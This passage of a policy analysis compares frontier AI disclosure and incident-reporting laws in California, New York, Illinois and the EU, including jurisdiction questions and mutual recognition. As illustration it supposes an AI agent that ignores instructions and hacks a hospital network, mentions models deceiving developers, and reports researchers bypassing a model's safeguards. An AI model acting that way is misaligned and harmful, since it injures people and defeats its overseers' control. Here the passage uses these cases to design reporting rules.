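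Britain would do better to place some duties on companies within its jurisdiction. A British firm that runs Kimi for its customers cannot describe how Moonshot trained it, but can disclose whether Moonshot has published a risk report and what tests the firm itself has run. A platform that hosts the weights could display the same information beside the download button. These duties would not stop a criminal from using the model, but ordinary customers would learn if nobody had published an assessment.

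Customers can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. If a British act counted only the developer's own sales, a developer could avoid it by selling to a cloud company in the United States that then sells to British customers. The act should therefore cover models offered "directly or through another company". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly treat supply through a cloud service as one way to place a model on the EU market.

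The developer should still write the documents, because it ran the tests and the cloud company may have seen only the published results. CSIS notes that the California and New York acts place duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also placed some on companies that supply computing power. The cloud company could have the simpler job of checking that a filing exists before it lists the model. This would also help enforcement, since a large cloud company is more likely than a foreign developer to have offices and customers in Britain.

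*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, what it knows and how it can respond. On that principle, a cloud company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi should be responsible for access to its own service, and Moonshot should be responsible for the risk assessment, but the principle does not ensure that Moonshot has written one.

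If a rule applies only to models sold in a country, a developer can avoid it by not selling there. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-handling models in the EU, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its licence for Llama 3.2 then did not allow companies based there to use those models, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. The dispute was more about privacy law than catastrophic risk, but a developer could respond to a disclosure law in the same way.

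Withholding a model from a country protects it from only some of the model's dangers. If a model were withheld from Britain, people elsewhere could still use it to attack a British hospital. The European Commission's guidelines address part of this problem. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. It may be unable to fulfil them without the developer's test results.

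A country can also apply its law to the company instead of the model. SB 53 requires a framework that applies to all of a large developer's frontier models, while New York's act covers only models with a link to the state. Suppose a developer sells last year's model in Britain and withholds this year's. A British act with New York's wording would impose no duties on the developer for the new model, but a company-wide rule would require its framework to cover both. The developer could still avoid the rule by leaving Britain, but it would have to give up its existing sales there.

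These cases suggest that a country should base different duties on different connections to the developer. Offering a model in the country, including through free weights or indirect sales, is a fair reason to require a framework and a transparency report. Actual or imminent harm in the country is a fair reason to require an incident notice from any developer. Developers should send summaries of in-house use to the government of the country where they build or run the model, because other governments would find it hard to justify asking for them and almost impossible to check them.

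### Whether foreign developers publish under the state laws

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had not, and the institute urged France's Mistral to publish a full framework. The index did not grade Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

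This does not prove that anyone broke the law. The Carnegie Endowment observed in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models used too little computing to count as frontier models in California. Some of the other companies may also have been below the computing or revenue threshold. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so EU officials may have documents that the public does not.

The missing frameworks do count against voluntary promises, since Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the Seoul commitments.

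Better evidence should come in 2027 from New York's and Illinois's lists of registered developers, but the lists alone will not show whether a missing foreign developer is below a threshold or ignoring the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, puts New York's penalty for failing to register at $1,000 a day, which comes to only $365,000 a year. Other breaches can cost up to $3 million each, but the state would have trouble collecting either penalty from a company in Beijing.

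### The US order of June 2026

CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. This is essentially correct, but CSIS's analysis ends in June, and the Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

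| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction |
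| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access, including worldwide access to Fable 5 |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws. The company suspended access for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check their nationality. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) confirmed that global access had returned but called the company's settlement with the administration a fragile truce.

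The government's legal authority for the order was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

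The department often sends private letters that require a licence for particular exports, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States. Lifting the order did not settle whether the department could issue another. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, Sol.

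Whatever the order's legal merits, Anthropic obeyed it the same day because it is an American company that the US government can easily punish. The Dutch fine, by contrast, left officials wondering whom they could pursue. A hospital in Manchester that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model the day Anthropic complied. The British government had not made the decision and could not read the order, which the US government never published.

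Countries lost access to Fable 5 without having passed disclosure laws, which also weakens the common argument that a foreign country risks losing access to models if it passes one. A disclosure law would not have prevented the loss, but a government that knew which of its hospitals and banks depended on one model could at least have planned for an interruption.

### The price of reaching too far

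A small country still has reason to worry about losing access. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue worldwide, including $10 million from one small country. If that country copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, a single violation could cost the developer $600 million, or 60 years of local sales. The developer might reasonably leave even if the paperwork were easy. Capping fines in proportion to local revenue could reduce this risk, but a cap low enough to keep the developer in the country might be too low to deter violations.

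Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year and kept its service unchanged. Complying with a disclosure law costs much less, so companies have less reason to leave.

Conflicting laws are easier to manage, at least for public documents. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let American competition claims proceed against London insurers even though British law allowed what they had done. The Court found no true conflict because the insurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. By that test, a developer faces no conflict if Britain requires it to publish a document and its home country allows it to.

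Confidential reports are harder to obtain from Chinese developers. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a British regulator asked Moonshot for an unredacted risk assessment, Moonshot could plausibly answer that it needed Beijing's permission first. An exception for foreign secrecy laws would avoid demanding reports that companies cannot legally provide, but it would also let a government shield its own companies from the reporting rules.

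Another objection is that this arrangement is undemocratic. If every developer writes its documents to meet California's rules, California's legislators decide what the rest of the world learns, including how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Foreign governments can pass their own laws, but many could make little use of the reports they received. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

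The objection is weaker against disclosure than against other rules with worldwide effects, such as the June order, which took a decision away from people in Kenya. They did not choose SB 53, but they can read what it makes companies publish, and their government can still decide what to do about it.

Trade retaliation is the hardest objection to answer, because a country can face it even when its law is fair. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In December his trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral, if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American firms.

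A country that adopted only what SB 53 requires would have a good defence, because three US states impose the same duties on the same companies and its law would apply equally to Moonshot. It could also point out that Washington itself restricts trade in AI. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) classed the June order as certainly harmful to foreign commercial interests. But the White House also opposes the state laws, so it may not be persuaded by their example, and it could still impose a tariff even if the country won the argument.

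The size and form of the penalty probably matter more. Fining an American company hundreds of millions of dollars is more likely to draw a response from the White House than publishing a list of developers that have failed to file. A government could also stop buying from those developers, which would reduce their revenue without requiring a court to collect a fine. A country that sells much of its output to the United States may be willing to use only these weaker penalties.

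## How one set of documents could satisfy several governments

A frontier developer that sells one model in California, New York and the EU may have to report the same accident to all three, on different forms and by different dates. Most of the extra work is duplication, which the developer can handle by sending all three the fullest report by the earliest deadline. Conflicts, where one government demands what another forbids, are rarer and come mainly from secrecy laws. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but the state does not appear to have accepted one yet. The act does not let California accept foreign rules in the same way.

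### One breach, three reports

Suppose a developer in San Francisco sells an AI agent in all three places and has signed the EU Code. The agent runs on a frontier model. On 6 May 2027 the developer finds that the agent has ignored its instructions and broken into the network of a hospital in Antwerp. The developer shuts the agent down that day, and the hospital restores its systems overnight. At noon on 10 May the hospital tells the developer that an infusion pump stopped during the break-in and that a patient was injured. On 17 May the developer's investigators confirm that the agent caused the injury.

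| Report | What starts the clock | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first report | 6 May: the developer knows its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 11 May |
| New York | 10 May: it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that loss of control injured someone | Noon on 13 May |
| California | It "discovers" the incident, arguably on 10 May or 17 May | 25 May or 1 June |
| EU, progress report | The first report | 8 June, then at least every four weeks |
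| EU, final report | The developer resolves the incident, say on 1 July | 30 August |

On 6 May the developer did not have to report the break-in to either state, because a break-in that injures nobody is usually not a critical safety incident. The injury made it one, and neither state's definition requires the injured person to be in the United States.

The forms also differ between the two states and the EU. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four facts as California's act. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists seven for the first report and two more for later ones.

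| Information | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date | Start and end dates |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | Chain of events |
| Why the event qualifies | Yes | No |
| Whether in-house use was involved | Yes | No |
| The harm and who suffered it | No | Yes |
| Which model was involved | No | Yes |
| Material showing the model's involvement | No | Description |
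| The developer's response | No | Yes |
| What officials should do | No | Any recommendations |
| Root cause and related near misses | No | In later reports |

The first nine rows would make a single form for all three governments. If the developer sent it to all of them by 11 May, it would meet every first deadline. Illinois would need a copy too, on much the same schedule as New York. Even specialists can confuse these rules. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets it at 72 hours.

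### Where the rules truly conflict

The rules in the Antwerp case differ but do not conflict. The developer can obey all of them by meeting the shortest deadline and reporting every fact that any of them requires.

The Code, however, lets a developer redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires. The developer could leave out the patient's name if EU privacy law required it, but the Code has no such exception for US law. If the US government had classified the technique the agent used, describing it fully to the AI Office could be a crime in the United States. The developer could try to show in some other way that it had complied with the AI Act, but it would still have to explain the omission to the AI Office.

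SB 53's redaction rules make no exception for foreign law. If the French government classified a weapons test, a French developer would need another ground, such as public safety, to redact the result in California. The developer could probably avoid revealing the secret, since SB 53 requires only a summary.

Governments also differ in what they may do with a report they receive. When New York's office passes an incident report to another government body, the copy stays exempt from New York's public records law. But if the recipient is a foreign ministry, its country's law determines whether a journalist can obtain the copy. A developer might therefore write its report as if it will go to the possible recipient with the weakest confidentiality rules.

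A developer that expects enforcers from several governments to read the same document might also say less in it, to guard against the most aggressive prosecutor. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm doubts that this will hold in practice, and the Commission's assurance does not bind California's attorney general. Governments that share a form should also agree that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

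### A common template

A common template would remove much of the duplication without changing any government's definitions or deadlines. Governments would agree on the fields, but each would still receive its own copy and judge it under its own law. The nine-field form shows that this is easy for incident reports.

Risk assessments are harder to fit into a standard form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for safety cases, which set out claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A developer might claim that its model cannot guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, argue that making the weapon requires certain laboratory tasks, and give results from tests on those tasks as evidence. The paper also describes a registry through which several agencies could share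 verified safety cases, compare systems and trace changes.

The method's worked example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which provides little evidence of how the method would work for a frontier model. A template also can't make two companies' answers comparable if one uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for measuring a model's help with weapons, as OpenAI does, and the other uses today's tools.

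### How SB 53 accepts another government's rule

Equivalence can save more work than a template, because the regulator accepts compliance with another authority's rule as compliance with its own. The California Legislature wrote such a mechanism into SB 53:

1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal rule must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's rule on incident reports, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
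2. A developer that wants to follow the federal rule declares this to Cal OES.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rule to the extent that it meets the federal one.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law.
5. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

The fourth step matters most because without it, a company could escape a state law by promising to follow a federal document that nobody enforces. Federal guidance is usually not binding, but a developer that chose to follow designated guidance would be bound by it in California. A large developer that then failed to report an incident would probably face the state's usual fine.

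The condition about purpose rules out many existing federal rules, including the one on cybersecurity disclosures by public companies, which exists to inform investors.

The mechanism covers incident reports only. A developer that used it would still owe California its framework, its transparency reports and its summaries of in-house use. The other two states changed the design:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
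|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a rule? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes, it "shall" designate at least one that qualifies |
| State duties the federal rule can replace | Incident reports | Incident reports | The whole act, on its wording |
| Must the federal rule require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state get a copy of each report? | Not necessarily | Yes, at the same time | Not necessarily |

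New York's copying rule fixes a weakness in California's version. A federal rule can qualify in California without requiring any report to the state, so Cal OES could approve one and then stop receiving incident reports.

Illinois's version may go too far. It treats a developer that follows a designated federal rule as complying with "this Act", which includes the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. But none of its conditions expressly limits this to federal rules that require publication. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as replacing only the corresponding state requirements. That reading is more sensible, and the state agency could adopt it by designating only federal rules that require publication.

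Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal alternative. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers to the state's own portal and mentions no such alternative. New York's and Illinois's clauses do not take effect until January. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework, so there is also little to designate.

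The mechanism would be most useful if Congress passed a federal minimum that left state laws in force, as the SAFE AI Act's outline proposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not enforce their own incident rules, so they would have no enforceable incident rules to waive.

### Wording that would reach foreign law

California could extend the mechanism by changing "federal" to "federal or foreign" wherever it appears in the designation and declaration clauses. A country writing its own law would do better with a fuller clause, such as:

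> The regulator may designate a law, regulation or code of another jurisdiction, in whole or in part, if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those of this Act. A developer that relies on the designation must send the regulator a copy of each report when it files the original. Failure to meet the designated requirements is a breach of this Act.

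The words "in whole or in part" matter because one regime is rarely stricter than another on every point. The EU Code covers more kinds of harm than SB 53 and requires more facts, and its longest deadline for a first report matches California's usual 15 days. But SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even when nobody is hurt, and the Code has no such category. If the developer caught the deception before it led to a breach, the episode might just be a near miss, which the Code covers only as background to a serious incident.

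California could therefore accept the Code for incidents that cause harm and keep its own rule for deception. New York could not easily accept the Code even for incidents that cause harm, since most of the Code's deadlines are longer than New York's. The EU would have trouble accepting New York's reports, which arrive sooner but contain much less.

The separate Illinois bill that would have accepted the EU's safety requirements shows how such a clause can go wrong. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer needed a suitable safety protocol and had to either agree to be bound by the EU requirements or give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The clause did not say that a developer would lose this protection if it then broke the EU requirements. SB 53 avoids this gap by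 making such a failure a breach of state law.

### Mutual recognition and the 1991 securities system

Under mutual recognition, two governments agree to accept each other's rules. Securities regulators have tried this with documents much like these. In 1985 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for comments on two ways to treat companies that sell shares in the United States, Britain and Canada at once. The three countries could design a common prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, or each could accept the others' prospectuses. The SEC pursued the second option, but only with Canada, and the two countries' multijurisdictional disclosure system began in 1991.

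Under this system, a Canadian company can sell shares in the United States using a prospectus prepared mainly under Canadian rules. The SEC usually leaves the review to Canadian officials. The company can also use its Canadian annual disclosures, with some American additions. For most offerings, it must have reported in Canada for at least a year, and outside investors must hold at least $75 million of its shares. Canada gives large American companies similar treatment.

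The SEC accepted Canadian documents because Canada's rules and regulators resembled its own, and because preparing a second set was expensive enough that some companies had excluded American shareholders from offers to avoid it. The SEC still kept some control. American investors can sue over false statements in the Canadian documents. When Congress required executives in 2002 to certify their companies' reports personally, the requirement also applied to Canadian companies in the system.

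AI disclosure lacks many of the conditions that made this work. An EU Model Report contains far more than a Californian transparency report, so the EU would lose a great deal of information by accepting the Californian one. No Californian official reviews a transparency report, so a foreign government that accepted one would be relying entirely on the developer's word. California could more reasonably rely on the AI Office, which receives the full evidence, but only if the office had the staff to examine it and could tell California what it found. The SEC has been cautious even under better conditions, and by 2025 it had not extended the system to any country besides Canada.

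A US state also has less freedom than the SEC to make agreements with foreign governments. The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for some other agreements. California still linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's constitutional challenge to the arrangement. It would be safer for each side to designate the other's rule separately. This would have nearly the same effect as mutual recognition, and either side could withdraw without breaking an agreement.

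### A shared technical standard

Governments could also leave their laws as they are and refer to the same technical standard. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that laws should define acceptable behaviour and standards should specify how a company demonstrates it. Their main precedent is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which gave companies a practical way to organise compliance with EU privacy law. They propose a machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system from country to country.

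A common file format for risk information could spread without a treaty. The software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, became a practical requirement for many suppliers through a US executive order and government purchasing rules. A country could likewise require the risk format in its government contracts before it had a law.

However, the proposed file's core measures are bias, energy use and the origin of training data, none of which shows whether a model poses catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping control. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, while an AI standard would have to cover how a model behaves, which can change with new prompts. A standard could sensibly specify now how to report a test, including the sample size and the tools the model had, but it could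 not yet specify a score that proves a model safe.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects and more than 200 US laws and regulations, and finds that companies are unsure which to follow. Adding another standard helps only if governments agree to use it.

### What developers want, and the risks

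Developers have proposed harmonisation themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as enacted allows such substitution much more narrowly. Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that "could be applied at the federal, state, or international level", as quoted by CSIS. Google's charitable arm funded the study by Faveri and colleagues, which recommends that governments make their AI rules more consistent.

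The companies have a fair point about cost, since rearranging the same facts for each of ten offices gives none of them more information. But a common rule can be a weak one. CSIS calls the measures most widely accepted by governments and companies a "minimum common denominator". It found that, of the nine schemes it compared, only Anthropic's proposal lacked security measures such as protection for model weights. Wasi and colleagues favour standards but warn that large companies can shape them in ways that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

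If a country accepts several foreign regimes, a developer will choose the easiest. The problem gets worse if those regimes accept other regimes in turn. Suppose Britain accepted New York's 72-hour rule, and New York then designated a federal rule with a four-day limit as substantially equivalent. A developer could argue that meeting the federal rule satisfied British law, although Britain had never approved it. Britain could prevent this by accepting only New York's own rule, not the substitutes New York accepts.

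A country that adopts another country's rule by reference loses some control over it, because the foreign legislature can change the rule. The adopting country can instead designate the text as it stood on a particular date and review any amendment before accepting it. Its own standards may also change. If California adopted the wider incident reporting that its governor proposed in November, a federal rule that matched SB 53 today might no longer qualify.

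A country that relies on a foreign regulator may find that the regulator is too busy to examine a report, or that the regulator's government uses recognition as leverage. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, though the exchanges' rules had not become worse. A country that relied on the EU's AI Office for incident reports could lose them in a similar dispute.

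These risks are much smaller when a government accepts a foreign document than when it accepts a foreign regulator's judgement. In the Antwerp case, Britain could accept the report the developer wrote for Brussels, receive it on the same day, and still fine the developer if the report was false. The developer would avoid nearly all the work of writing a second report. British officials would also save some work by accepting the AI Office's view that the developer had responded adequately, but they should do so only if they can see the evidence behind that view.
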